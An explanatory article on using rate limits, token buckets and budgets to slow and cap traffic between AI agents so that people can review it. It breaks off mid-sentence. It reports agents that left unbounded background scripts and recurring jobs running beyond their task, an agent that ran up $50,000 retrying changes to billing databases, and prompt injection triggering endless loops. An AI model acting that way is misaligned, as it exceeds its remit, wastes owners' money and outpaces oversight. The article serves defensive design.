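# Rate limits and throttling as speed controls on traffic between AI agents

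## What rate limits are for when the callers are agents

A rate limit caps how much a sender may send in a given time, for example 60 requests a minute. Web service operators introduced these limits to keep any one customer from overloading a server. AI agents now call the same services and message each other, often faster than a person can follow, and the limits are also used to slow that interaction.

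An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A weather service's API, for instance, accepts a place name and returns a forecast. Most services require an access key, a secret string sent with each request to identify the sender's account. A sender's quota is the amount that a rate limit allows it. Throttling means enforcing the limit by delaying or refusing the excess.

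An agent is a program that takes several steps and uses tools or sends messages without a person approving each one. Most current agents run on a large language model. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous cycle of planning, acting, reflecting and improving, whereas a plain chatbot gives one response per prompt. That cycle makes an agent's traffic hard to predict, since nobody fixes the number of steps beforehand. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes an automated workflow at the code-hosting company GitHub that only needed to scan changes to local files. In a single run, it called a repository search tool 342 times, though the job didn't require that tool. Those calls made up 58 percent of all its tool calls.

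### How agents reach services and each other

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a common format for connecting agents to tools such as databases and search engines. Its specification lets a language model find and call tools on its own, but recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

A second format, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is for delegating work from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque. The caller can read an agent card, a file that lists what the agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The caller then receives a task number and a series of status reports, but can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. So it has no direct way to tell whether the other agent is doing the work itself, passing it to five others, or sending part of it back to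 where it came from.

Agents also interact on shared platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for agents, where one agent's post can set off replies from many others.

Companies often put a gateway, a server that every request must pass through, in front of their tools, models and agents. This makes the gateway a convenient place for a rate limit. The July 2026 version of MCP made this easier by requiring requests over the web to include headers (labels sent ahead of the message body) that name the operation and, for a tool call, the tool. According to Kearns, a gateway can therefore apply a rate limit without reading the message body.

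### The path of one request

Suppose a planning agent asks a supplier's agent for a quotation, and the supplier's gateway runs the limiter in MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy*. MuleSoft sells software for managing APIs, and one of its sample settings allows each user 10,000 tokens a minute. Tokens here are the word fragments in which language models read and write text. (In a token bucket, a common design of limiter, the word means something else: a permit to send one message.)

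When the message arrives, the limiter identifies whose quota it counts against. The operator chooses whether to assign quotas by client program, logged-in user or IP address (the network address the request came from). The limiter then counts the tokens in the message and checks whether the sender has enough left in the current time window. If so, the gateway passes the message to the supplier's agent. The reply counts against the same quota, so a sender can't get around the limit with short prompts that draw long answers. Once the quota runs out, the gateway refuses further requests until the window resets. Each response also includes the size of the quota, the amount left and the time until the next reset, so a well-written agent can slow down before the gateway refuses its requests.

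A server that refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit can return the HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined the code for the web as a whole. The server may add a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait before the next attempt. The standard does not require servers to use the code, because answering every message in a flood takes resources, and a server under attack may do better to drop the connection. An agent whose connection is dropped isn't told why or how long to wait.

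A rate limiter should check each request before any work on it begins. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires the limiter to act before any tool runs and forbids refused requests from leaving drafts or other side effects behind. Otherwise, an agent that kept retrying could leave many half-finished actions in the system.

Gateways differ in how they handle requests when the rate limiter fails. MuleSoft's limiter returns an error if it cannot identify the sender. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) gateway normally requires each request to pass every active limit, but according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, it lets the request through if the limiter is down or cannot identify the sender. This keeps customers' systems running during a fault, but it also leaves agents without rate limits until the fault is fixed. AWS warns customers not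 to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary.

### Delaying and refusing

A gateway can queue excess requests before refusing them. Tyk, another maker of API gateways, offers a setting that queues requests over the limit and retries them at intervals. In one example, the gateway makes up to five attempts, one second apart, before it returns a 429. Tyk uses the word "throttling" only for this queueing. MuleSoft has a similar control for sudden spikes. Its sample settings allow two requests a second, hold an extra one for 499 milliseconds, and let no more than five wait. The queue has to be short because each waiting request ties up a thread, one of the gateway's units of processing.

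The choice between delaying and refusing a message matters more with agents than with people. If two agents keep answering each other endlessly, a delay slows the exchange, but the messages still arrive. A refusal interrupts the exchange, and what happens next depends on the sending program, which may wait, give up or try again immediately. If it tries again immediately, the refusals lead to more traffic. *OpenPort Protocol* lists retry storms and polling loops (programs repeatedly checking whether something has changed) among the problems its limits should guard against. It also asks for refusals in a stable, machine-readable form, so that the software around an agent can recover by fixed rules instead of leaving the model to decide what to do.

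### Three jobs for a limit

The oldest purpose of rate limits is to protect capacity. A server can handle only so many requests at once, and a limit keeps one sender's burst from crowding out other senders' requests. To set the limit, an operator needs to know how much load the server can handle, but almost nothing about the senders.

Limits also cap spending, which has become more urgent because each step of an agent's work may involve a paid call to a language model. Microsoft says the limits on its Azure Databricks gateway, set in queries or tokens per minute, are a way to manage both capacity and costs. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes a typical accident in which an agent retries a failing tool all night and uses up its token budget because nothing capped its consumption. AWS argues that a single measure is not enough, because a retry loop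 shows up as many requests, a hard reasoning task as many tokens, and a long research session as a connection that stays open with little traffic.

The newest use of rate limits is to slow interaction between agents so that people or other controls have time to act. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose this in *Distributional AGI Safety* for markets in which agents trade with one another. They base the design on the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too violently. Automatic monitors would watch for anomalies such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents. The response would begin locally, with higher transaction costs or a rate limit on the fastest agents, and could go as far as a pause on all non-essential activity. After a halt, the market would resume full operation only once the anomaly had been classified and, if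 necessary, contained. The proposal is still a design, and they write that such markets need prototypes and evaluation.

Human review depends on how fast agents act. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to judge an action can handle 120 an hour. An agent limited to 60 actions a minute can produce 3,600 in that hour, so the reviewer would see only one in thirty. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a capable system might overwhelm its human checkers by volume alone. A limit meant to keep review possible has to be based on the reviewer's pace, regardless of the server's capacity.

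Slowing traffic gives time to respond only when harm builds up over many actions. *OpenPort Protocol*, for example, calls for limits on each access key so that a thief with a stolen key cannot rapidly copy a whole database. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), rate limiting reduces the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. An agent can transfer money to the wrong account with one request, which any limit above zero would allow. AWS sells a separate control for such cases, which checks each request against what the agent has already done in the session.

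### Why a good capacity limit can be a poor brake

AWS lists a default limit of 1,000 transactions per second for each customer account on its hosting service for agents, which is reasonable for protecting a large data centre. Two agents stuck exchanging courtesies, each needing ten seconds to compose a reply, would together send one message every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and could go on for months. Their traffic is one ten-thousandth of what the limit allows, so the limit never takes effect. Lowering it to a hundredth of its current level would not affect them either, though it might well shut out legitimate customers at busy hours.

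Cost limits can miss the same exchange for a different reason. API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets* describes the controls in AISIX, a gateway that handles both model traffic and A2A calls. A limit on text tokens does not cap A2A calls, because the gateway does not count their tokens. It also records each A2A call at zero cost, so they add nothing to tracked spending. If a key has used up its budget on model traffic, the gateway blocks its A2A calls too, but a loop made only of A2A calls would never exhaust that budget. Meanwhile, the agent receiving the calls may be running up a large bill for its own model on another account. API7 tells operators to limit requests or simultaneous calls instead.

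Companies now sell rate-limiting products specifically for agent traffic, but these have little in common beyond the code they return when they refuse a request. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* announced per-user limits across tools, models and agents in August 2026. Kong's *Rate limit A2A traffic* shows operators how to limit requests to an airline's booking agent to five per 30 seconds, a limit kept low for testing. MuleSoft suggests its general rate-limiting and spike controls for MCP and A2A servers.

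| Gateway | What the limit counts | Who counts as one sender | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Requests, model tokens, open connections | The user or other caller, by login identity | Any request, while the limiter is down |
| MuleSoft (A2A token limit) | Text tokens in messages and replies | Client, user or IP address, as the operator chooses | Files, status checks, agent cards |
| Kong | Requests, including requests for agent cards | The IP address, unless the operator adds a login | The rest of a reply that has already begun |
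| API7 | Requests and simultaneous calls | The access key | Text tokens, cost, agent cards |

An operator who moved from one gateway to another and kept the same number would end up with a different limit.

Whether any of these limits can work as a brake depends partly on whether it damps a runaway loop, an exchange in which each output triggers further outputs and nothing in the exchange ends it. A cap may stop such a loop, hold it at a steady pace or, as with the two polite agents, never take effect.

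The other question is who counts as one sender. Nottingham and Fielding deliberately left this open in 2012, and the table shows that vendors have answered it differently. A limiter that counts by access key gives a company's fifty agents a single quota if they share a key, so one faulty agent can use up the quota for all of them. The same limiter gives fifty quotas to one operator who opens fifty accounts that look independent, known as Sybil identities. *OpenPort Protocol* requires limits on the combination of key and IP address, which makes a stolen key less useful but does not reveal who is behind it.

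Ghumare notes in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that a signature on an agent card protects the card against tampering, but whoever reads the card must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the signing key. Ghumare also points out that one request can pass through A2A to a second agent, which then calls MCP tools through a gateway. A limiter at the A2A step would count the request against the agent that asked for the work, while one at the tool gateway might count it only against the agent that carried it out.

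## Choosing what to count, the burst size and the refill rate

An operator setting a rate limit has to decide what to count, how much a sender may use at once and how fast the quota refills. The token bucket has separate settings for burst size and refill rate, which makes it a useful standard for judging other limiters.

### The token bucket

The limiter keeps a count of tokens for each sender. The bucket starts full, with b tokens (the burst size), and gains r tokens a second (the refill rate) until it is full again. Each message spends one token. If less than one token is left, the limiter refuses or delays the message. The limiter only needs to store the count and the time of the last message, because it can work out the refill when the next message arrives:

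```
when the limiter starts:
    tokens = b
    last = now

when a message arrives:
    tokens = min(b, tokens + r * (now - last))
    last = now
    if tokens >= 1:
        tokens = tokens - 1
        accept the message
    else:
        refuse the message
```

In any interval of t seconds, this bucket accepts at most b + rt messages, because each accepted message uses one token and the bucket starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, gives the same bound for packets of data.

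With a burst size of b = 20 messages and a refill rate of r = 1 message per second, a sender can get up to 80 messages through in a minute: 20 at once and then one each second. Over an hour the limit is 3,620, almost all of it from the refill rate. A faulty agent that sends five messages a second empties this bucket in about five seconds, after 25 messages. From then on the limiter refuses four out of every five.

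### Other ways to count

A leaky bucket limiter adds one unit to a bucket for each message it accepts, drains the bucket at rate r, and refuses any message that would make it overflow. With matching settings, it accepts exactly the same messages as a token bucket. Some engineers use "leaky bucket" to mean a queue that releases messages at a fixed rate and allows no bursts, so it is worth checking which one a product offers.

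The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA), which comes from telecommunications, stores only one number per sender, the time tat at which the next message would be due if the sender kept a steady pace. With a normal gap T between messages and an allowance τ for early arrival, the limiter accepts a message at time t if t ≥ tat − τ, and then sets tat to max(t, tat) + T. This is equivalent to a token bucket with r = 1/T and b = 1 + τ/T, so a gap of 1 second and an allowance of 19 seconds reproduce the bucket above.

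Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, moved to GCRA after years of counting past requests in a database. Most of its limits had covered a week. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) explains that a subscriber could use up the week's quota in moments by repeating one request, and then had to wait days. Under GCRA, the quota refills gradually. The number of stored times later rose from 12.6 million to over 30 million within a week, with no noticeable slowdown.

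A fixed window counts messages and resets to zero at regular intervals. If the limit is 60 a minute, a sender can send 60 messages in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. That is 120 messages within two seconds, while the token bucket with the same long-run rate would accept 22. MuleSoft's *Rate Limiting Policy* starts the window at the sender's first request, but this barely reduces the burst. A sender can open the window with one message, then send 59 just before it closes and 60 just after, which is 119 within seconds.

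A sliding window always covers the last 60 seconds. An exact version must store the time of every message. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes an estimate that needs less storage, used at the network company Cloudflare. Suppose a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under a limit of 50. In an analysis of 400 million requests, the method wrongly allowed or limited 0.003 percent of them. Desgats preferred it partly because burst size and average rate are not always easy to tune.

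The estimate assumes that the previous minute's traffic was spread evenly. A sender that sends 60 messages at the end of one minute and then one a second can get almost 120 through in 60 seconds, though not in a single burst.

| Method, set for 60 a minute in the long run | Most accepted in 2 seconds | Most accepted in 60 seconds | Stored for each sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, b = 20, r = 1 | 22 | 80 | A count and a time |
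| GCRA, T = 1 s, τ = 19 s | 22 | 80 | One time |
| Queue releasing one message a second | 3 | 61 | The waiting messages |
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | A count and the window's start |
| Sliding window, exact | 60 | 60 | The time of each recent message |
| Sliding window, estimated | About 60 | Almost 120 | Two counts |

When a limit counts usage over a window, a longer window allows a larger burst at the same average rate, because a sender may use the whole quota at once. The sample settings for MuleSoft's A2A limit, which uses a sliding window, include 10,000 model tokens a minute and 50,000 per five minutes. Both have the same average, but the second allows five times the burst. A third sample, 5,000 per ten seconds, allows half the burst of the first but three times the average.

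### Setting the numbers

The refill rate should match the pace of whatever is slowest behind the limit. For servers, AWS advises operators to load-test a limit before setting it and not to raise it beyond what they tested. If a human reviewer takes 30 seconds per action, the refill rate r should be 1/30 per second, shared among all the agents that person watches.

The burst size then determines the longest wait. If 20 actions arrive together, the reviewer finishes the last one after ten minutes. In general the wait is at most b/r, so an operator who wants every action reviewed within two minutes should set b to 4.

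The burst also has to cover ordinary work. An agent that connects to an MCP tool server sends several requests in a row before it gets any result. agentgateway's *Rate limiting for MCP*, a guide to a gateway for agent traffic, sets a sample limit of five requests a second with a "burst" of 10. The gateway adds the two, so the bucket holds 15. Each tool call in the guide's test takes three requests, and five calls succeed before the gateway starts refusing requests.

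A bucket that is too small can waste a lot of work. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling coding agents, one session may use 50,000 to 500,000 model tokens over dozens of calls, each dependent on the one before. If a call fails partway through, the agent typically can't recover and loses its work so far. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) recommends rate limiters for callers that can change their pace without affecting the outcome. A coding agent meets that condition only if the software around it waits and retries. Otherwise, refusing a new session wastes less work than refusing the thirtieth call of an existing one.

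Two token buckets in series can limit short-run and long-run traffic separately. Suppose the first has b = 5 and r = 1 token per second, and the second has b = 100 and r = 1/30 token per second. Each message needs a token from both buckets, so a sender can send at most 65 messages in a minute and 220 in an hour. The first bucket alone would allow 3,605 in an hour.

Not every gateway supports such a pair. MuleSoft's request limit accepts several quotas with different windows, including windows measured in hours. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists only windows of seconds and minutes for the AWS agent gateway. Even a limit of one request a minute allows 1,440 a day, so a lower daily ceiling has to come from another control.

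### What counts as one unit

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but a request count doesn't show how much work each one takes. On its agent gateway, AWS counts one request whether it finishes in 50 milliseconds or streams an answer for 90 seconds. Gateways also differ in which requests they count. Agentgateway counts three to five requests in a typical tool-call session because it includes connecting and listing the tools, while API7 counts only the tool calls. A limit of five a second therefore allows roughly one session a second on agentgateway and five tool calls a second on API7.

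Request counting fails most clearly when one request fans out into many. Suppose a user may send an agent ten requests a minute, and for each request the agent consults five others, which each call ten tools. The user stays within the limit while the tools receive a total of 500 calls a minute. The GitHub workflow that made 342 needless search calls would have counted as one request where someone started it. Microsoft advises operators to enforce limits at every entry point and to control the number of simultaneous calls wherever requests fan out.

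Model tokens track the cost of running a language model more closely than requests do. One AWS sample allows each caller 300 requests and 50,000 model tokens a minute, whichever runs out first. A caller that averages more than about 167 tokens per request will reach the token limit first. Most agents send long prompts, so only the token limit matters for them. At 50,000 tokens a minute, the largest session in *HiveMind*'s range would take at least ten minutes.

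Reading a token and writing one can take different amounts of compute. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) measures a client's usage as a weighted sum of input and output tokens. If output tokens had twice the weight of input tokens, a request with 1,000 tokens in and 200 out would count as 1,400 units.

A cap on simultaneous calls limits agents that hold connections open for a long time. AWS labels this setting "connections per second", but it counts calls in progress. The cap also covers a gap in token limits, which control how much a client uses but not how long others wait. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) examined two schedulers designed to share a model fairly and found that one heavy client could still make another wait up to ten times longer for its first token. That was only about 25 percent better than having no fairness mechanism.

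*CONCUR* (2026) calls a fixed cap on simultaneous agents insufficient because agents alternate between generating text and waiting for tools, so the memory they need changes even when their number does not. It proposes admitting more agents while memory is available and reducing their number when it runs short.

Most budget holders care about money, so converting a limit into money can be a useful check. At $10 per million tokens, a single agent running nonstop at a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute costs 50 cents a minute, or $720 a day. A spending cap can prevent that, provided the gateway records a price for every kind of call.

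### Shared caps above individual ones

When each agent has its own limit, the group's total limit grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents each have a bucket with b = 20 and r = 1, they can send 2,000 messages at once and 8,000 in the first minute. The textbook chapter derives the general rule that N senders with the same settings together behave like one sender with a burst of N × b and a refill rate of N × r.

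According to the chapter, the full N × b is needed only when every sender bursts at the same instant, so network engineers can often plan for much less. That is less safe with agents, because a hundred copies of one program may all react to the same news item or all retry when the same window resets.

A shared bucket above the individual ones limits the agents' combined traffic. With b = 200 and r = 20, the hundred agents can send at most 200 messages at once and 1,400 in a minute, whatever their own buckets hold. The individual limits are still necessary, because without them one agent could drain the shared bucket.

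For its agent gateway, AWS recommends checking each request against both a group limit and a per-user limit. In its example, a group of basic users shares a quota of 100 requests a minute, and each user may send at most 20. Five busy users can still use up the group's quota and block a sixth, so how well each user is protected depends on the sizes of the two limits.

In agentgateway, an operator can set one rate limit for the whole gateway and another for a single route. The route's limit replaces the gateway-wide limit for traffic on that route, so the gateway-wide limit doesn't cap total traffic.

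Shared caps also differ in how they divide capacity when there isn't enough for everyone. If the limiter delays messages and every sender has a backlog, senders receive throughput in proportion to their own refill rates. In the textbook's example, two senders with rates of 2 and 3 packets per millisecond share a rate of 4, and each gets four fifths of its own rate. If the limiter refuses messages instead, each new token goes to the first agent to try after it arrives, which favours the agents that retry most often.

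### Limits by caller, target and tool

A gateway can keep separate buckets for each caller, target (the server or agent that receives the call), tool, or combination of these. A per-caller limit stops one agent from crowding out others, but the callers' combined traffic can still overload the target. A per-target limit prevents that overload, but one heavy caller can use up the whole limit.

Tools on the same server may need different limits. Tyk points out that a single limit is either too strict for cheap tools or too loose for expensive ones. Its gateway keeps a separate counter for each pair of tool and agent key, so ten agents calling the same expensive tool each have their own quota. A sample in the agentgateway guide instead gives each tool one counter shared by all callers, with a limit of three calls a minute for each expensive tool and ten for each of the others.

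AWS's wildcard entries are easy to misread. An entry that allows any user 50 requests a minute gives each user a separate bucket, so 100 users may send 5,000 requests a minute. Omitting the wildcard is even riskier, because if the only entry names one user, everyone else is subject only to AWS's own service limits.

The value that separates the buckets has to stay the same across a client's requests. If an operator used a request's serial number, each request would open a new bucket and the limiter would never refuse anything. Having too many buckets also uses a lot of memory. MuleSoft calculates that one counter for every public IPv4 internet address would need about a terabyte.

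AWS applies rate limits before it checks access rights, so an agent that keeps calling a forbidden tool uses up quota that others may share. Setting that agent's limit for the tool to zero blocks its calls without using the shared quota.

### Where the counter sits and how late it acts

Large gateways run as several identical copies, or replicas. If each replica keeps its own counter, four replicas with a limit of 60 requests a minute can together let through 240 a minute. agentgateway's local limits work this way. MuleSoft replicas can share one quota only if the operator sets up common storage for it. If a replica then can't read the shared quota, MuleSoft refuses the request by default, which is the opposite of AWS's default.

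MuleSoft's gateway lengthens shared windows that are shorter than ten seconds, so a limit of 10 requests per 5 seconds becomes 20 per 10 seconds. The average rate stays the same, but the largest possible burst doubles.

Checking a shared counter also takes time. Cloudflare kept separate counters in each data centre and updated them in the background, so that ordinary requests did not have to wait. As a result, a sender that crossed the limit could get a few more requests through before the servers detected it.

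Token limits act later still, because nobody knows the length of an answer until the model has finished it. AWS deducts an estimate of the input before it forwards a request and corrects the count after the response. Suppose an agent with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute starts 40 calls at once, each with 500 tokens of input. The estimates add up to 20,000, so every call passes. If each answer runs to 4,000 tokens, the calls use 180,000 tokens in total. A cap of five simultaneous calls would limit the overshoot from unfinished answers to about 20,000 tokens.

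On AWS, a change to a limit can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. If an operator sets a runaway agent's limit to zero, the agent may therefore keep sending requests for another half a minute, which at 100 requests a second means 3,000 more requests.

### Signs of a badly set limit

When requests are refused at peak times even though the daily average is low, the cause is usually that several senders share a quota sized for their typical use. AWS's *Mastering Amazon Bedrock throttling and service availability* gives an example in which three applications share a quota of 150 requests a minute. If they peak together at 75, 50 and 50 requests a minute, the total is 175, and some requests fail. The operator can cap each application or ask for a larger quota.

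A rate limit can also refuse requests while servers are idle. *Taming the Titans* (2025), a survey of systems for running language models, notes that limits on request frequency can leave capacity unused. A token bucket does not pass an idle sender's share to anyone else, so an operator who wants that has to add a rule that lets other senders borrow it.

A limit that often blocks ordinary users may suit one application but not another. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) analysed traffic on a production service and found that normal request and token rates differed sharply between applications. A uniform limit could mark many harmless users as abusive. Separate limits for each application would fit such traffic better than a higher limit for all.

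A limit that never rejects a request may be set high, or it may not apply to the traffic at all, for example because a wildcard is missing. Sending a deliberate burst from a test account will show which is true.

Some wasteful traffic gets through even when rate limits work as designed. At Let's Encrypt, clients with expired domains or faulty settings made nearly half of all attempts to order a certificate, and almost none of those attempts succeeded. In late 2024 its engineers began counting consecutive failures for each account-domain pair and pausing the pairs that kept failing. Frank reports a considerable drop in resource use, with no disruption to legitimate traffic.

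## Working out whether a cap can stop a runaway loop

The loop gain, R, is the average number of new messages that each message triggers. The exchange dies out by itself if R is below 1, continues at a steady pace if R is 1, and grows if R is above 1.

Two agents that always answer each other have a gain (R) of 1. In a channel of ten agents, each message reaches nine others. If every agent replies to a tenth of what it reads, R is 0.9, and one opening message leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 messages in all. If every agent replies to a fifth, R is 1.8, and traffic nearly doubles with each round of replies. If every agent keeps replying to a tenth, adding two agents to the channel still raises R from 0.9 to 1.1.

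### What a cap does to a growing loop

Suppose replies take d seconds and all pass through one token bucket that refills at r tokens a second. Once the initial burst is gone, the bucket gains r × d tokens per round, so it can accept at most that many messages. If x messages get through in one round, the number that get through in the next is

```
min(R * x, r * d)
```

When R is above 1, traffic multiplies by R each round until it reaches r × d. From then on, each round produces R times as many messages as the bucket can accept. The limiter refuses a fraction 1 − 1/R of them, which lowers the effective gain to 1. Any dip in traffic leaves tokens unspent, so traffic grows back to the cap and the gain doesn't stay below 1.

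For example, a loop with R = 2 and a reply time of 10 seconds might run through the earlier bucket, with b = 20 and r = 1 per second. The first five rounds, of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 messages, pass in full. At 50 seconds, 32 messages arrive, but the bucket holds only 14 tokens, so 14 pass. From 60 seconds onwards, ten messages pass in each round. After five minutes the bucket has accepted 295 messages, whereas an uncapped loop would in theory have sent more than two billion. But the capped loop is still running, at 86,400 messages a day.

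The traffic doubles every ten seconds, so it would reach a cap ten times as high only about 33 seconds later.

A cap can end a loop if it refuses every message for a whole round and no agent tries again, because nothing then remains to trigger more messages. A token bucket does this reliably only if it gains less than one token per round, which here means fewer than six messages a minute. A fixed window does it more easily. With a limit of 60 messages per clock minute, the example loop uses up the first minute's quota at 50 seconds. It uses 58 messages of the next quota at 60 seconds and the last two at 70 seconds. The four replies to those two arrive at 80 seconds, when the quota is used up, so the limiter refuses them and the loop ends. The stop-and-start pattern that makes fixed windows poor at smoothing traffic is useful here, though a single agent that tries again after the reset would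 restart the loop.

### Refusing, queueing and total budgets

If the gateway queues the excess instead of refusing it, the backlog grows by (R − 1) × r messages a second. In the example, 276 messages are waiting after five minutes, and a new one would wait more than four and a half minutes for delivery. Even if the operator then shut down the agents, the gateway would keep delivering old messages for that long unless someone emptied the queue. Real gateways limit the queue's length, so they soon start refusing messages anyway.

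The choice between refusing and queueing excess messages matters most when the gain is exactly 1. If two agents take turns replying faster than the cap allows, the first refused message ends the conversation unless the sender retries. A queue lets the conversation continue at the capped rate.

A total budget is a fixed number of messages, model tokens or dollars that an exchange may use, without refills. With a budget of 100 messages, the example loop ends after 110 seconds under the token bucket and after 60 seconds with no rate limit. The rate limit controls how quickly the loop does damage but not the total, which depends on the budget.

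| Control on the example loop | Messages accepted in five minutes | State of the loop at five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 2 billion, in theory | Doubling every 10 seconds |
| Token bucket, refusing | 295 | Running at one message a second |
| Token bucket, queueing | 295 | The same, with 276 messages waiting |
| Fixed window, 60 a minute, no retries | 120 | Ended at 80 seconds |
| Token bucket and a budget of 100 | 100 | Ended at 110 seconds |

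A budget works only if the loop can't renew it. If each task has its own budget of 100 messages and an agent can open two new tasks before it runs out, the number of tasks can keep doubling. The budget has to cover all the work that follows from the original request, which requires a way to mark related messages, such as a hop limit that each message carries. The budget also has to be large enough for the longest legitimate job.

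### Nine days of conversation

People can easily shut down the wrong exchange when nobody has measured its gain. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one of them offline. It turned out that a person had been setting them off again by posting every few messages. The exchange needed outside input to continue, so its gain was probably below 1.

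The incident led the researchers to try to start loops on purpose. Their agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines and could send email, run programs and post on Discord, a chat service. In the first attempt, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until they stopped changing. Ash lengthened the intervals between checks, declared the files stable after about three minutes and stopped.

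The second attempt was a trap in which Ash had to write the time of its last check to a file and also watch that file for changes, so every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background scripts, neither with a stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash pointed out the waste of resources but left the scripts running. A rate limit on messages doesn't affect a script that only reads and writes files on the agent's own machine.

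For the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare it with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes it cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the fourth, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That instruction set the gain at 1. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 model tokens. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

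Nine days is 12,960 minutes, so the two agents used fewer than five model tokens a minute. MuleSoft's sample limit of 10,000 a minute is more than 2,000 times higher. At $10 per million tokens, the conversation would have cost 60 cents. If a typical message was 200 tokens, the agents posted about once every 43 minutes, and a request limit low enough to interfere with them would have blocked almost any normal use.

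A token budget would probably have missed it too, because a budget large enough for the coding sessions in *HiveMind* would have allowed most or all of this exchange. A limit on the conversation's age or number of turns would have ended it.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Only one of their four attempts produced a lasting conversation, and that was because they had told both agents to keep replying. They also cite earlier research in which prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in text that an agent reads) started endless action loops more than 80 percent of the time.

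### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes a much faster loop. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) recounts the incident in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The loop, which involved no attacker, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

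The average call cost about $3.33, and the agent made at least 250 calls a minute. With a cap of 60 calls a minute and a burst size of 20, it could have made 3,620 calls in an hour, costing about $12,000, or roughly a quarter of the actual loss. But the agent would still have been spending $200 a minute, and the bill would have reached $50,000 in a little over four hours.

Churchill recommends that the system check a limit before each paid action and, if the next call would exceed it, halt the agent and alert a person. Halting is essential because this agent had already responded to one failure by trying again, and under an ordinary rate limit it could have treated each refusal as another failure. A total budget of 200 calls would have kept the charges to about $670.

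Neither figure includes the harm from the disrupted transactions, which depends on what the agent changed in the databases. A few bad changes could do as much harm as thousands, so Churchill would let such an agent propose corrections but require a person or a second check before they are applied.

### The $23.7 million book

Some loops send very few messages but amplify a number with each round. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen followed one on Amazon, where two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were selling new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's account. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The gain per round is the product of the two multipliers, about 1.268.

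Eisen suggested that profnath wanted to price just below the competition, and that bordeebook didn't have the book and was charging enough to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. Each pricing rule makes sense when the other seller's price is fixed.

On the day Eisen's laboratory discovered the prices, they were $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011). Ten more rounds at a gain of 1.268 would bring the higher price to about $23.7 million, which agrees with the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April reported in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011).

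A request limit would have been useless here, since each seller changed its price only about once a day. Slowing the sellers further would have delayed the outcome without changing it. Starting from $134.97, the price takes about 51 rounds to pass $23 million. That is about seven weeks at one round a day, a year at one round a week, or less than an hour at one round a minute.

The episode also shows why resetting a loop may not end it. According to Anderson, profnath noticed the price and cut it to $106.23. Bordeebook promptly moved to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. The cut had left the gain above 1, and by 23 April the price was back up to $237.19.

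To bring the gain below 1, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21 percent. Alternatively, bordeebook could have based its price on something that profnath's price did not affect, such as the price of used copies, which started at $35.54. Eisen pointed out that neither seller's software had a sanity check on the prices it produced. If there had been a maximum price, the price would have climbed to it and stayed there, as traffic does under a cap.

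### When slowing a loop makes it swing

Some loops correct errors, as when a thermostat turns on the heating because a room is cold. Delaying the corrections can make such a loop unstable.

Control engineers use "rate limiter" for anything that restricts how fast a signal can change. In an aircraft, the motors that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail have a top speed. If the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster than the surfaces can follow, they fall behind. For a smooth, repeating command that requires k times the available speed, the lag as a fraction of a cycle is

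```
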